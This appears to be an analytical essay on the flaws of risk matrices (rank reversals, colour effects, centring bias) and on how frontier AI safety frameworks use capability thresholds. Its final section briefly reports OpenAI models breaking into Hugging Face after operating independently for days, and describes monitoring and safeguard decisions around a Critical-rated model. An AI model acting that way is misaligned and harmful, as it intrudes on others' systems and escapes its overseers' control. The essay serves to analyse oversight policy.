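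Vatanpour and colleagues had to generate four artificial hazards, from a curve fitted to the twelve real ones, to produce a reversal. Two of these were rated medium with risks of 0.21 and 0.50, while a real virus with an observed risk of 3 was rated low. The test was mild, since all twelve infections were low or medium risks. The severities were also the researchers' own judgments, in powers of ten. They conclude that practitioners should keep the matrix but let it "inform, but not drive" decisions. Cox's case is best read as a proof that matrices can do worse than chance, not that they usually do. A user who knows nothing about how the hazards are distributed cannot rule out that a matrix will do worse than chance.

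### Scoring conventions in the oil industry

Cox's conditions have had little effect on practice, at least in the petroleum industry. For *The Risk of Using Risk Matrices* (2014), Thomas, Bratvold and Bickel searched the library of the Society of Petroleum Engineers and found 527 papers that mention risk matrices. They kept papers from 2000 onwards that both recommended a matrix as best practice and demonstrated one, then removed those that repeated an example, which left 30. All 30 broke at least one of Cox's conditions. In eight of them, the colours allowed a yellow (medium-risk) outcome to have a higher expected loss than the outcomes in red cells.

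The review also identified problems that earlier critics had missed. The most striking is that the ranking of risks can depend on the direction in which designers number the categories. A higher number meant a worse category in 25 of the papers and a better one in the other five. Thomas and colleagues applied both conventions to a published example in which an oil well loses drilling fluid, with three possible outcomes. The table adds the expected losses, calculated from their single cost figure for each outcome.

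| Outcome | Likelihood | Cost | Expected loss | Score if high numbers are worse | Score if low numbers are worse |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Severe fluid losses | 40% | $3 million | $1.2 million | 5 × 4 = 20, ranks first | 2 × 3 = 6, ranks second |
| Well-control problems | 10% | $12.5 million | $1.25 million | 3 × 5 = 15, ranks second | 4 × 2 = 8, ranks third |
| Blowout | 5% | $50 million | $2.5 million | 2 × 6 = 12, ranks third | 5 × 1 = 5, ranks first |

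A blowout goes from last place to first even though no estimate or boundary has changed. The usual convention, which gives worse categories higher numbers, ranks the three outcomes in the reverse order of their expected losses. The cost of a blowout is a rough assumption, because the top category starts at $20 million and has no upper limit. Assuming a higher cost would make ranking a blowout last even harder to justify.

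With six categories, reversing the numbers turns a risk's ratings a and b into 7 − a and 7 − b, whose product is 49 − 7(a + b) + ab. If two risks have the same sum a + b, the one whose numbers are closer together has the larger ab, and so the larger product under both conventions. A larger product means a worse rating under the usual convention but a better one under the reversed convention. This is why well-control problems (3 and 5) and a blowout (2 and 6), which both have a sum of 8, change places.

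Reversing the numbers in the example matrix, so that lower scores are worse, would put the two floods at the start of this section in the right order. The 24% flood would score 2 × 4 = 8 and the 1.2% flood 3 × 3 = 9. But it would also create new reversals. A 26% chance of two deaths would score 1 × 5 = 5 and rank above a 4.9% chance of 950 deaths, which would score 9 even though its expected number of deaths is about 90 times as high.

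Thomas and colleagues then kept the outcomes fixed and moved the category boundaries. They set the lowest likelihood boundary at 1% and made each later boundary a fixed multiple of the one before. With higher numbers for worse categories and a multiple of 2.15, well-control problems rank first and the other two outcomes tie. With a multiple of 2.20, well-control problems rank last. With 2.25, severe fluid losses rank first, well-control problems second and a blowout third. The first change happens because one boundary rises from 9.9% to 10.6%, past the 10% likelihood of well-control problems. The second happens because another boundary rises from 4.8% to 5.1%, past the 5% likelihood of a blowout. A designer would have no reason to prefer one of these multiples to another. With the usual numbering, however, moving the cost boundaries instead did not change the ranking.

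Their remaining complaint is that scores distort the distances between risks. They measure this with the "lie factor", which Edward Tufte devised for misleading charts. It is the relative change in a quantity divided by the relative change in the number that represents it. Between the third and fourth cost categories of the drilling matrix, the typical cost rises 380%, from $625,000 to $3 million, while the score rises 33%, from 3 to 4. The lie factor is 380/33, or about 11. In one of the papers they reviewed, the average lie factor was 96 for consequences and 5,935 for probabilities.

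This is the weakest of their criticisms. Any scale with logarithmic steps, including the magnitude scale for earthquakes, has a high lie factor, and it misleads only people who read the numbers as proportional to the quantities. But multiplying the scores encourages that reading. Wolters Kluwer gives an example from the British aviation regulator's guidance, where a "remote" and "hazardous" event gets twice the score of an "improbable" and "major" one, as if it were twice as risky.

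### What colours do to decisions

Most readers notice a cell's colour before any number. A council that wants less red in its matrix may therefore favour small measures that move a risk out of a red cell, like the sandbags that halved a flood's score, over measures that save far more lives without changing the colour.

In *Do colored cells in risk matrices affect decision-making and risk perception?*, Proto, Recchia and colleagues (2023) tested whether people favour reductions that change a risk's colour. They started from fuzzy-trace theory, which holds that people decide mainly by the gist of information, such as "this one is red", and less by the exact figures. In two randomised controlled studies, they asked participants to choose between ways of reducing a risk and to state how much they would pay for a reduction. The studies covered the usual format, in which each cell has one colour,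 and an alternative in which a cell can be split between colours. Sutherland and Protopopescu describe the alternative in *Which risk should I fix?*, a poster from the same Cambridge group.

Participants tended to favour reductions that moved a risk from one colour to another, even when these were not the better choice. Highly numerate people showed this tendency most, and it may be absent in others. Sutherland and Protopopescu point out that highly numerate people are also the most likely to use a matrix at work. This weakens a defence of matrices that relies on trained users.

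The evidence is preliminary. When Proto and colleagues looked separately at reductions at different impact levels, the effect did not appear consistently, and they call for replication. They suggest that a designer who wants to inform people without bias should consider leaving colour out, while one who wants people to act once a risk passes a set level could place the colour boundary there. The position of the boundary is therefore a policy choice. If it comes from a convenient cut in the scores, it steers people towards a threshold that the designer did not deliberately choose.

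People may also respond differently to risks of the same colour. According to the University of Leeds' *Using categories to communicate risk information* (2026), a briefing on warnings such as those for severe weather, red warnings in the UK always cause concern. Among amber warnings, people tended to worry more about a likely event of moderate severity than about an unlikely one of high severity. If the public responds to risk matrices in the same way, it would tend to neglect the same rare catastrophes that multiplied scores rate too low.

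### Does a screening tool need the right order?

When Bratvold presented the petroleum review to other engineers, some replied that matrices were good communication tools despite their flaws. He answered that with a matrix "we are having the wrong conversation", according to Oil IT Journal's *Fatal flaws in risk matrix*. Thomas and colleagues are slightly more generous in the review, where they allow that a matrix may be better than nothing because any method that gets people to discuss the risks of an activity will help.

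A better defence is that a matrix is for screening risks. Talbot lists directing decision makers to the highest-priority risks among its benefits, and according to guidance from the UK Ministry of Defence, a matrix can pick out high-consequence issues for more detailed study. On this view, nobody should use the scores to decide which of two serious risks is worse. The matrix only has to flag serious risks for a second look, and the people who review them can use the original estimates.

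The defence is sound if the risks that the screen sets aside are all small. Weak consistency requires something close to this, so Cox's argument supports this use of a matrix as long as the designer colours the cells accordingly. Multiplied scores fail this condition in the example matrix, because a council that examines only risks scoring 8 or more ignores the 0.19% chance of 95,000 deaths. If the council instead ignores only the green cells in the table of expected deaths, no correctly placed risk that it ignores exceeds 2.5 expected deaths. However, it then has to examine the risks in 18 of the 25 cells instead of 13.

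The defence does not apply to organisations that rank risks by score and deal with them in that order. Thomas and colleagues say this is normal procedure in the oil industry. In the drilling example, engineers who followed the usual scoring would deal with the blowout last.

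## Do assessors crowd into the middle categories?

Rank reversals happen even when every risk is in its correct cell. Ratings become even less informative if centring bias keeps assessors away from the ends of each scale. If an assessor always replaces a 1 with a 2 and a 5 with a 4, a risk that belongs in the lowest cell of the example matrix scores 4 instead of 1, and one that belongs in the highest cell scores 16 instead of 25. The highest score is then 4 times the lowest instead of 25 times.

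A large number of middle ratings does not prove this bias. If a council rates forty floods and puts thirty of them in the 1% to 5% row, its assessors are biased only if fewer than thirty belong there. Showing that requires the true likelihoods, and the studies of real matrices below have only the ratings.

### Ratings from one company

The most detailed data come from two engineering programmes at a single company. Smith et al. (2009), in *Risk Matrix Input Data Biases*, report three patterns in industrial ratings: likelihoods cluster in the middle, severities are too high, and the two ratings tend to rise together, which they call a diagonal bias. Siefert and Smith (2010), in *Cognitive Biases in the Risk Matrix*, give the counts:

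| Category | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Likelihood | 58 | 272 | 754 | 288 | 40 | 1,412 |
| Severity | 20 | 145 | 538 | 599 | 110 | 1,412 |

More than half of the likelihood ratings are in category 3, and 93% are in the middle three categories. Whatever the cause, this clustering makes the matrix less useful for distinguishing risks. If each risk's two ratings were independent, two risks drawn at random would share a cell about one time in eight, compared with one time in 25 if risks were spread evenly over the 25 cells.

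Siefert and Smith did not start from the counts. They derived their hypotheses from prospect theory, Daniel Kahneman and Amos Tversky's account of how people choose between risky options. In this theory people give small probabilities too much weight and large ones too little. Siefert and Smith use the formula

π(p) = p^δ / [p^δ + (1 − p)^δ]^(1/δ),

where p is the true probability, π(p) is the weight it gets, and δ is about 0.69 for losses. With δ = 1 there would be no distortion. With δ = 0.69, a probability of 1% gets a weight of 4%, 10% gets 17%, 50% gets 45% and 90% gets 77%. Siefert and Smith therefore expected likelihood ratings to move towards category 3, with high ones moving further than low ones.

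The formula is a doubtful basis for this prediction. Kahneman and Tversky's weights describe how strongly a probability affects a choice, not what people think the probability is. Someone who pays too much for insurance against a 1% risk may know that the risk is 1%.

Even if the weights were beliefs, they would explain only a small part of the clustering. Suppose true probabilities are spread evenly from 0 to 100% and each category is 20 percentage points wide. The formula then puts 13%, 28%, 30%, 20% and 8% of risks in categories 1 to 5, compared with 4%, 19%, 53%, 20% and 3% in the company's ratings. On the unequal steps of the example matrix, the formula predicts no centring. It raises every probability below about 38%, and the top row starts at 25%, so it can move a risk up a row but never down.

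The ratings also don't show the predicted difference between high and low likelihoods. There are 330 ratings below category 3 and 328 above it. Category 5 has fewer ratings than category 1 (40 compared with 58), but a difference of that size could easily be chance.

Siefert and Smith then compared the likelihood counts with a normal curve with a mean of 3 and a standard deviation of 0.78. The curve predicts 676 ratings in category 3, 78 fewer than the actual number. The chi-squared statistic, which measures the total mismatch, is about 35 when calculated from their counts, and they reject a curve if its statistic exceeds about 10. A logistic curve, which has a sharper peak, fits better but still fails, with a statistic of 22. These tests show that the ratings have an unusually sharp peak, but not that they are biased, because there is no reason to expect unbiased ratings to follow a normal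 curve.

The tests also assume that every rating is a separate judgment. Siefert and Smith describe the 1,412 points as original and current ratings in one place and as original ratings in another, and they mention a smaller set of 665. If the larger set counts most risks twice, the two statistics should be nearer 17 and 10, and the logistic curve becomes a borderline fit. Siefert's master's thesis, *Cognitive biases in risk management* (2007), lists the individual scores from an earlier version of the data with 742 records. Fifteen consecutive entries are scored 2 on both axes, and the last twelve are scored 3 on both. These look more like default values or scores entered in batches than 27 separate assessments.

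### Raised severities and the diagonal

Severity ratings peak at 4 rather than 3. Siefert and Smith attribute this to dread, novelty and lack of control, which make harm seem worse, and to engineers feeling a threat to the company as a threat to themselves. They report a chi-squared statistic of 600 against a normal curve. But a normal curve with the same mean as the ratings and a standard deviation of 0.8 gives only about 23, so nearly all of the 600 probably comes from the shift towards 4. In the earlier data, the most common severity rating was 3, at 41%, followed by 4, at 32%. Siefert took this as evidence for both centring and exaggeration. It may also be that people seldom bother to record risks that would do little harm.

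Siefert and Smith suggest that the diagonal pattern arises because assessors rate new risks high on both axes so that they can later show progress by moving them down. In their regression, the average likelihood rating is 2.2 plus 0.22 times the severity rating. The correlation is 0.22, so severity accounts for about 5% of the variation in likelihood. These figures only weakly support the suggestion, since adding one category to every rating on both axes would leave the correlation unchanged. A better test would compare the first rating of each risk with what later happened.

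However, selective recording does not easily explain the diagonal. If a company leaves out risks that are low on both axes and immediately deals with those that are high on both, the correlation between the remaining ratings should be more negative. The positive correlation could mean that fear of a hazard raised both ratings, or that the company's more severe problems really were more likely. The run of 2s in Siefert's list also contributes to the correlation.

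Siefert follows only one risk to its outcome. A supplier was developing a replacement for an obsolete avionics unit and disclosed late in the project that the new unit would miss one specification. The team rated the likelihood as a near certainty, which is the opposite of centring. The unit did miss the specification, but the company had deliberately made it stricter than the customer's requirement, so the project succeeded. Siefert concludes that the team overestimated both likelihood and severity. But the likelihood rating was wrong only if it was for failing to meet the customer's requirement, since the unit did miss the specification. One cannot check a rating against a known outcome without knowing exactly which event was rated.

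### Counts from other industries

Douglas Hubbard, a critic of scoring methods, found that 75% of responses on a five-point scale were a 3 or a 4, according to eight2late's *On the limitations of scoring methods for risk analysis* (2009). Thomas and colleagues add that his data came from information-technology projects. In their own review of 30 petroleum papers, six rated enough outcomes for a similar count. They counted scores between 2 and 4 on a scale of 1 to 5 as centred.

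| Ratings | Categories 2 to 4 | Categories 3 and 4 |
|---|---|---|
| Even spread over five categories | 60% | 40% |
| Siefert and Smith, likelihood | 93% | 74% |
| Siefert and Smith, severity | 91% | 81% |
| Hubbard, IT projects | not reported | 75% |
| Thomas and colleagues, likelihood | 83% | not reported |
| Thomas and colleagues, severity | 52% | not reported |

Thomas and colleagues say that their 83% confirms Hubbard's finding, but the two figures measure different things. Hubbard's 75% is more striking, because an even spread would put only 40% of responses in his two categories, 3 and 4. It shows that responses leaned towards the upper middle of the scale, not that assessors avoided both ends. Engineers who never used 1 or 2 and gave a quarter of their risks a 5 would produce the same figure.

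The severity scores in the petroleum papers are evidence against centring, because only 52% were centred, which is less than an even spread would give if the scales had five categories. Thomas and colleagues note that in four of the six papers, 90% of the scores on one axis or the other were centred, but choosing the more clustered axis in each paper inflates that figure. The papers are published demonstrations, whose authors may have chosen outcomes to illustrate the whole matrix. In one paper with 24 outcomes, 18 had a likelihood score between 2 and 4, and the other six had a 5.

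### Why assessors might prefer the middle

The simplest explanation is that people dislike giving extreme answers. Krisper cites earlier work and describes this as a general human habit. People don't always avoid extreme answers, though, since the most extreme scores in the Melbourne survey normally require a 1 or a 5 on one of the axes.

There is better evidence that people take cues from the scale. Siefert and Smith describe an experiment by the psychologist Norbert Schwarz in which two groups stated how many hours of television they watched per week. One group's options began with 1–4, 5–8 and 9–12 hours, and the other's with 1–2, 3–4 and 5–6. In Siefert's account, both groups mostly chose a range near the middle, which meant 9–12 hours in one group and 5–6 in the other. The groups were chosen at random, so the scale must have influenced the answers.

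Schwarz attributes the effect to people's assumption that the middle of a scale is the usual value. An assessor who regards a flood as fairly ordinary might therefore choose category 3, whatever its boundaries are. The effect should be strongest for assessors who have no number in mind or whose matrix describes its categories only in words, and weaker for someone who has worked out a likelihood of 8% and only has to find the matching row.

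Verbal probability terms also distort estimates. The psychologist David Budescu and colleagues tested how people understand the terms used by the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change. Thomas and colleagues report that participants gave values from 43% to 99% for "very likely", which the guidelines define as at least 90%. That definition leaves far more room to misread the term downwards than upwards, so misreadings pull the average towards the middle.

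This makes risks seem more moderate to people who read a finished matrix, but it does not explain why assessors choose middle categories, so it does little to explain the clustering in the company's data. It may even reduce clustering, because an assessor who thinks "very likely" begins at 43% will put more risks in the top category than the designer intended.

A third mechanism is partition dependence. Craig Fox and Robert Clemen found that when people divide probability among several categories, they tend towards giving each an equal share, so their answers depend on how the designer divided the scale. Suppose a flood expert believes there is a 4% chance that a flood would kill more than 1,000 people, but moves a fifth of the way towards equal shares. Two of the five severity categories in the example matrix are above 1,000 deaths, so equal shares would put 40% there, and the expert's answer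 becomes 0.8 × 4% + 0.2 × 40% = 11.2%. If the designer merges those two categories, leaving four in total, the equal share is 25% and the answer falls to 0.8 × 4% + 0.2 × 25% = 8.2%.

Partition dependence matters most in surveys that ask experts to spread probability over severity levels, such as MIT's survey on AI risks. In an ordinary matrix the assessor chooses a single category, and partition dependence pushes that choice towards the middle only if the assessor chooses the average category rather than the most likely one. Suppose an assessor using a five-category scale is 70% sure that a risk belongs in category 5 and 30% sure that it belongs in category 4. The average is 4.7, which rounds to 5. If partition dependence moves the probabilities one fifth of the way towards equal shares, the average falls to 0.8 × 4.7 + 0.2 × 3 = 4.36, which rounds to 4. But category 5 is still the most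 likely one, with a probability of 60%, so an assessor who chooses the most likely category would still choose 5.

### Clustering without bias

Risk registers are a selective sample of hazards, because people leave out trivial risks and often deal with intolerable ones before anyone fills in the matrix. Siefert, writing from his experience as an aerospace engineer, adds that engineers and managers hide risks that could make them look bad.

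Such filtering can account for part of the clustering, but it explains empty outer categories much better than the company's peak of 53% in category 3. Suppose hazards are spread evenly across all 25 cells of the example matrix, and the council records only those that score between 4 and 12. This leaves 14 cells, ten of them in likelihood categories 2 to 4. The share of hazards in these three categories rises from 60% to 71%, but the share in category 3 barely changes, from 20% to 21%. Even a company that recorded nothing in categories 1 and 5 would have only a third of its risks in category 3 if the rest were evenly spread.

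But hazards need not be evenly spread. A designer who knows an organisation's usual risks may set the boundaries so that these risks fall in the middle, to leave room on both sides for unusual ones. A peak in category 3 then means the scale suits the organisation.

Even a rational assessor produces ratings that are more clustered than the true values. Suppose the true likelihoods in a register have a standard deviation of 0.7 decades, about the width of an inner likelihood category in the example matrix, and the assessor's evidence about each one has an error with a standard deviation of 0.5 decades. If both are normally distributed, the best estimate lies about a third of the way from the evidence to the average of the register, because 0.5² / (0.7² + 0.5²) = 0.34. These estimates have a standard deviation of only 0.57 decades. An assessor who ignored the average would use the outer categories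 more often but make larger errors overall.

There is fairly good evidence that likelihood ratings cluster in the middle categories, since the company's data and the petroleum papers both show it, but only weak evidence that this clustering is a bias. Severity ratings don't consistently cluster there. The company's lean towards the top of the scale, and the petroleum scores spread towards the ends. Centring bias is still plausible, mainly because of the experiments on response scales, but we can't estimate from these counts how many risks it misplaces.

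### What a decisive study would need

Siefert and Smith call for similar analyses of ratings from other companies. Such analyses would show how common the clustering is, but the same objections would apply unless the true likelihoods were known. A decisive study needs risks with known frequencies, such as infections whose rates have been recorded for many years or simulated events that participants can watch many times.

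The study also needs to assign assessors at random to scales with different boundaries. One group could use the likelihood categories of the example matrix, with boundaries at 0.2%, 1%, 5% and 25%, and another could use boundaries five times lower, at 0.04%, 0.2%, 1% and 5%. An event with a 10% likelihood belongs in category 4 on the first scale and category 5 on the second. Assessors who go by the likelihood will therefore give different ratings in the two groups, while those who avoid the end categories will choose 4 in both. The study would need about 200 people in each group to reliably distinguish a 10% rate of such avoidance from a 20% rate.

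Further groups should use six categories, so that none is in the middle. If people choose the middle to mean "don't know", their ratings should then spread out more. If they avoid extremes, ratings will still crowd into categories 3 and 4, and categories 1 and 6 will stay nearly empty.

Half of the participants in each group should also write down a numerical estimate before they see the categories. A participant who chooses category 4 on the second scale after writing 10% has avoided the end of the scale, but one who chooses it after writing 3% has read the scale correctly and made a poor estimate.

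Among the studies described here, Schwarz's television experiment comes closest to this design because it randomly assigned people to different boundaries. But it had no record of how much television each person actually watched, and participants recalled their own habits rather than judging rare events. Budescu's study had fixed numerical definitions to compare answers with, but it tested how people interpret a term, not which category they would choose for a risk.

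## How do frontier AI safety frameworks use likelihood and severity categories?

Frontier AI models are the most capable general-purpose AI systems of their time. Since an international summit in Seoul in 2024, twelve AI developers have published safety frameworks. These policies set out which catastrophic risks the developer tracks, such as AI help with biological weapons, and what it does about them. Most developers use capability thresholds rather than rating each risk in a matrix like the council's for floods. A capability threshold is a level of ability that triggers specified safeguards once a model reaches it.

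A series of capability thresholds ranks models on a single scale, by what they can do. The likelihood and severity of harm don't appear on that scale, but they are among the developer's reasons for setting a threshold where it is.

### The European Code of Practice

The EU's General-Purpose AI Code of Practice, which the European Commission released in July 2025, calls for explicit estimates of both likelihood and severity. The Code is voluntary, but the Commission says developers can rely on its Safety and Security chapter to comply with the AI Act's rules on systemic risks, meaning risks from the most advanced models. CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, called the chapter the clearest statement so far of how the EU expects developers to test and secure such models.

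Signatories to the EU's General-Purpose AI Code of Practice must estimate the probability and severity of harm for each systemic risk. Under the text in *AI Act Documents*, they may express the estimate as a risk score, a risk matrix or a probability distribution, or in another adequate format. The Code's examples are a one-word score, such as "moderate" or "critical"; a matrix in words, such as "probability: unlikely" x "impact: high"; and a matrix in numbers, such as "X-Y%" x "X-Y EUR damage".

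A regulator can learn more from some of these formats than from others. "Unlikely" needs a definition, as in any matrix, and a single word like "moderate" doesn't show whether the risk is a likely small harm or an unlikely large one. Two signatories could both comply while describing the same risk in different formats, and nobody could compare their estimates.

To decide whether an estimated risk is acceptable, signatories define tiers in terms of model capabilities, to which they may add risk estimates. The tiers must be measurable, and at least one must be above the model's current level. Signatories must also justify how the tiers keep the risk acceptable. If a risk is not acceptable, they must restrict or withdraw the model as necessary, add safeguards and repeat the assessment. A developer can therefore estimate a risk with a matrix but use capability tiers to decide whether to accept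 it, and it is up to the developer to connect the two. *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* (Ziosi, Plueckebaum and colleagues, 2026) notes that there is no specific guidance on how to present risk estimates so that they are useful for decisions and still show the uncertainty.

The Code also requires a safety margin that allows for abilities that improve after the assessment, tests that do not reveal everything a model can do, and safeguards that people get around. The Code does not specify the size of the margin, which only has to be "appropriate for the systemic risk". METR (2025), an organisation that evaluates AI models, has published an example framework based mainly on the Code, with placeholder sections for developers to complete.

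### What developers have written

*Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (Stelling, Murray and colleagues, 2025) scored the twelve companies' frameworks on 65 criteria adapted from industries such as aviation and nuclear power. No company defines the risk it would tolerate as a combination of probability and severity, and none publishes probability or severity scores for its scenarios of how a catastrophe could happen.

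Cohere and NVIDIA come closest to using a risk matrix. Cohere rates the likelihood and severity of various harms as Low, Medium, High or Very High, so each harm could be placed in a four-by-four matrix. NVIDIA defines risk as "likelihood x severity x observability". Adding a third factor makes the problems of multiplied scores worse. If each factor were scored from 1 to 5, the 125 combinations would give only 30 different products. Observability also plays no part in expected loss, so two harms with the same expected loss can get different scores.

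These ratings seem to have little influence on decisions. Neither company appears to connect them to its risk scenarios. Cohere has the highest score of the twelve for prioritising severe and probable risks (75%) but the lowest score overall (8%).

The table shows how likelihood and severity appear in six of the frameworks, as Stelling and colleagues describe them.

| Developer | Severity | Likelihood |
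|---|---|---|
| Cohere | Low to Very High | Low to Very High |
| NVIDIA | one of three factors in a score | one of three factors in a score |
| OpenAI | thousands of deaths or grave injuries, or hundreds of billions of dollars | no accepted probability |
| xAI | more than 100 deaths or over $1 billion | no accepted probability |
| Meta | named catastrophic outcomes, such as widespread economic damage through scams | no accepted probability |
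| Google DeepMind | "severe harm", undefined | "heightened risk", undefined |

OpenAI and xAI each draw one boundary on the severity axis and place all harms above it in a single category with no upper limit. In the example matrix, xAI's boundary would lie at the bottom of severity category 3 and OpenAI's at the bottom of category 4. The boundaries also equate lives with different amounts of money. xAI's figures imply $10 million per death, the same as in the top severity category of the US Department of Defense, while OpenAI's imply roughly $100 million per death or grave injury.

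The other six developers are Amazon, Anthropic, G42, Magic, Microsoft and Naver. Where likelihood appears in their frameworks, it can describe the safeguards rather than the harm. G42 wants its security to make it "highly unlikely" that a malicious person or organisation could obtain a model. Anthropic uses the same phrase for the chance that people could consistently get dangerous help from a model at its third safety level. Neither developer gives a number, so these standards depend on the same sort of verbal probability terms that readers of climate reports interpreted in very different ways.

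These findings describe the frameworks of 2025. Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Risk Analysis and Evaluation* (2025) compares versions from Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Meta and xAI that date from April to September of that year, and OpenAI has since announced a rewrite. The scores should also be treated with some caution. Stelling and colleagues judged whether a commitment was present, not how good it was. Their organisation, SaferAI, helped G42 write the framework that came third. They gave many criteria round scores such as 10%, 25% or 50% and combined them with weights, so the usual objection to adding up ordinal scores applies. Their ranking puts Meta one point ahead of Google DeepMind, while another assessment, AI Lab Watch, gives Google DeepMind 20% and Meta 5%.

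### Errors that remain on a ladder

Capability thresholds can separate models that are nearly the same. One of OpenAI's thresholds for AI that improves AI is progress at five times the 2024 speed, measured by the time between model generations. Models that speed up progress 4.8 and 5.2 times would therefore fall on different sides of this threshold.

Such errors have larger consequences in frameworks where each level has its own safeguards than in many matrices, because every error of one level changes what the developer must do. In the Northern Irish health service's matrix, by contrast, half of the possible one-category errors leave the grade unchanged. Under California's law SB 53, a developer that violates its own framework can also be fined up to $1 million, though Stelling and colleagues note that it remains legally unclear what counts as a violation.

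Cases that straddle two categories are also common, because tests give only a rough idea of what a model can do. The threshold for AI that improves AI requires the faster progress to be sustainable for several months, so a developer may not be able to confirm that a model has crossed it until long afterward.

Range compression depends on the number of levels. OpenAI's first framework had four: Low, Medium, High and Critical. The second version, from April 2025, kept only High and Critical. *OpenAI Preparedness Framework 2.0*, an essay on the forum LessWrong, considers the argument that the lower levels were not useful, since every decent model was at least Medium and everyone accepted the release of Medium models. It still describes the change as a loss, because the four levels gave people a scale for thinking about how dangerous different models were. Google DeepMind mostly uses a single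 threshold for each ability, which leaves two categories, below and above the threshold.

Each level also compresses a range of capabilities into one rating. OpenAI rated GPT-5.3-Codex High in cybersecurity in February 2026, and later gave GPT-5.6 Sol the same rating. The rating alone doesn't show whether the later model was slightly more capable than the earlier one or nearly Critical.

Rank reversal, however, normally needs two axes. If a developer measures ability correctly, a ladder with one axis never places a weaker model above a stronger one. Numbering the categories in the opposite direction also doesn't change the ranking, because the developer doesn't multiply the category numbers.

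If people read the ladder as a ranking of risk, it can again place a smaller risk above a larger one. Suppose one model has crossed a threshold, but strict safeguards leave only a 0.1% chance that someone uses it for an attack that kills 1,000 people. Another model is just below the threshold, but its developer lets anyone download it, which leads to a 1% chance of a similar attack. The first model is on the higher level, even though its expected loss is 1 death and the second model's is 10. A single developer can reasonably measure danger before safeguards, because it uses the ladder to decide which safeguards a model needs, but a regulator can't use the ladder to work out which model to worry about.

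A framework could instead define its tiers by expected harm, which is likelihood multiplied by severity. The Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative (2025) describes such tiers, each with its own mitigations. On logarithmic axes of likelihood and severity, they would be diagonal bands instead of rectangular cells. A larger risk could never get a lower tier than a smaller one, but two nearly equal risks could still get different tiers, and two very different risks could still share one. Developers would need estimates of likelihood and severity to use these tiers, and most of their frameworks lack them.

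Some thresholds also combine several conditions, which brings back additional axes. According to OpenAI's *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026), a model is Critical in cybersecurity if it can find unknown flaws and develop working attacks on them, at all severity levels, in many hardened critical systems and without human intervention. It is also Critical if it can plan and carry out new kinds of attack on hardened targets from start to finish, given only a general goal. Under the first condition, a model that can attack a thousand systems but occasionally needs a person's help ranks below one that can attack a hundred entirely on its own, although the second model is not obviously more dangerous.

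### OpenAI's boundary decisions in 2026

In February 2026, OpenAI treated GPT-5.3-Codex as High in cybersecurity as a precaution, the first time it had given a model this rating. According to Fortune's *AI safety experts say OpenAI's rogue models may mean the company has already blown past its own internal red lines* (2026), safety experts claimed that OpenAI had failed to apply the safeguards against misaligned behaviour that its framework required at this level. OpenAI answered that a model needs those safeguards only if it combines high cyber risk with long-range autonomy, the ability to work on its own for long stretches, and that GPT-5.3-Codex had not shown such autonomy.

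As OpenAI reads the rule, it amounts to a two-by-two matrix of cyber ability and autonomy, and the extra safeguards apply only in the cell where both are high. OpenAI also used different standards of evidence for the two. Where it was unsure about cyber ability, it assumed the higher level, but it required a demonstration of autonomy. If it had assumed the higher level for both, the safeguards would have applied. In July, OpenAI models broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. Fortune reports that they had operated independently for days, which would seem to meet the autonomy condition.

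The next case was Astra, a model still in development at OpenAI. On August 7, the company announced that it could not rule out that Astra was Critical in cybersecurity. It had reached this conclusion the night before, based on internal tests over the past few days and expert judgment. In response, it paused internal work on Astra that did not yet meet stricter security requirements and set up monitoring of all uses in which the model acts as an agent, including training and testing.

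In OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (August 18, 2026), this had become "preliminary evidence" that Astra "may meet" the threshold. By then, OpenAI had paused some of its training for two weeks and was holding back its largest planned training run, according to Axios' *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* (2026). The Next Web's *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach* adds that a new kind of monitoring, now mandatory for the most capable training runs, needs about 20% more computing power. Rounding up therefore took both time and computing power.

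On September 1, OpenAI wrote in *Path to Astra* (2026) that it now believed Astra met the Critical threshold. Its confidence had risen over 25 days from "cannot rule out" to "may meet" to "meets", but it gave no probability with any of these statements. OpenAI also changed how it described the threshold. In the August definition, the model finds and exploits flaws "without human intervention", but the September summary says "without a person guiding each step". A model that needs help at a few steps fits the summary but not that part of the definition. OpenAI was probably just simplifying for a wider audience, but the difference could affect whether a borderline model meets the threshold.

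OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra despite its Critical rating. Axios' *OpenAI to limit access to Astra's most powerful cyber tools* (2026) reports that OpenAI planned to limit the most advanced cyber features to a small group of testers. Two days later, OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026) announced the release of Astra as the most capable model the company had ever broadly deployed. Critical is the framework's top level, so the next models could become much more capable without changing level. The EU Code requires at least one tier that the model has not reached, so a developer using these levels would have to add one above Critical.

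In *Managing frontier AI risk* (November 18, 2026), OpenAI says it has held back its next model, GPT-6.1 Astra, because the model needed more time to meet the company's safety standards. OpenAI now requires stronger evidence that a model behaves as intended throughout training, and a safety review before the model moves from research to internal use or from internal use to release. At each stage, it judges whether the combined protections are sufficient for the model's abilities and access, which is closer to assessing the remaining risk than a capability threshold is.

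### How much evidence should a threshold require?

A developer that is unsure whether a model has reached a threshold can go by its best estimate, act early or wait for positive evidence. Suppose, as in the flood example, that test results scatter around a model's true ability with a standard deviation of s. A developer with a safety margin of 1.64 s acts once the result is no more than 1.64 s below the threshold. A developer that waits for positive evidence acts only when the result is at least 1.64 s above it. The table shows how much a developer's approach affects the chance that it applies the stricter safeguards.

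| True ability | With a safety margin | Best estimate | With positive evidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 s below the threshold | 36% | 2% | below 0.1% |
| 1 s below | 74% | 16% | 0.4% |
| At the threshold | 95% | 50% | 5% |
| 1 s above | 99.6% | 84% | 26% |
| 2 s above | above 99.9% | 98% | 64% |

The right choice depends on how bad each kind of error is. If failing to apply the safeguards to a dangerous model is 19 times as bad as applying them unnecessarily, the developer should apply them whenever the chance that the model has crossed the threshold exceeds 1/(1 + 19) = 5%. Applying safeguards too early may also be less wasteful than it seems. If each new model is more capable than the last, the developer would soon have had to do most of that work anyway.

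A "cannot rule out" standard creates a safety margin that grows with the developer's uncertainty. If the developer must act unless it is 95% confident that the model is below the threshold, the margin is 1.64 s, whatever s is. A developer with worse tests then has to act earlier, which gives it a reason to improve them. A fixed margin doesn't create this incentive, and if s doubles, the chance of missing a model at the threshold rises from 5% to 21%. Requiring positive evidence that the model is above the threshold rewards poor testing, because safeguards become less likely to apply as s grows. For a model above the threshold by the original value of s, doubling s lowers that chance from 26% to 13%.

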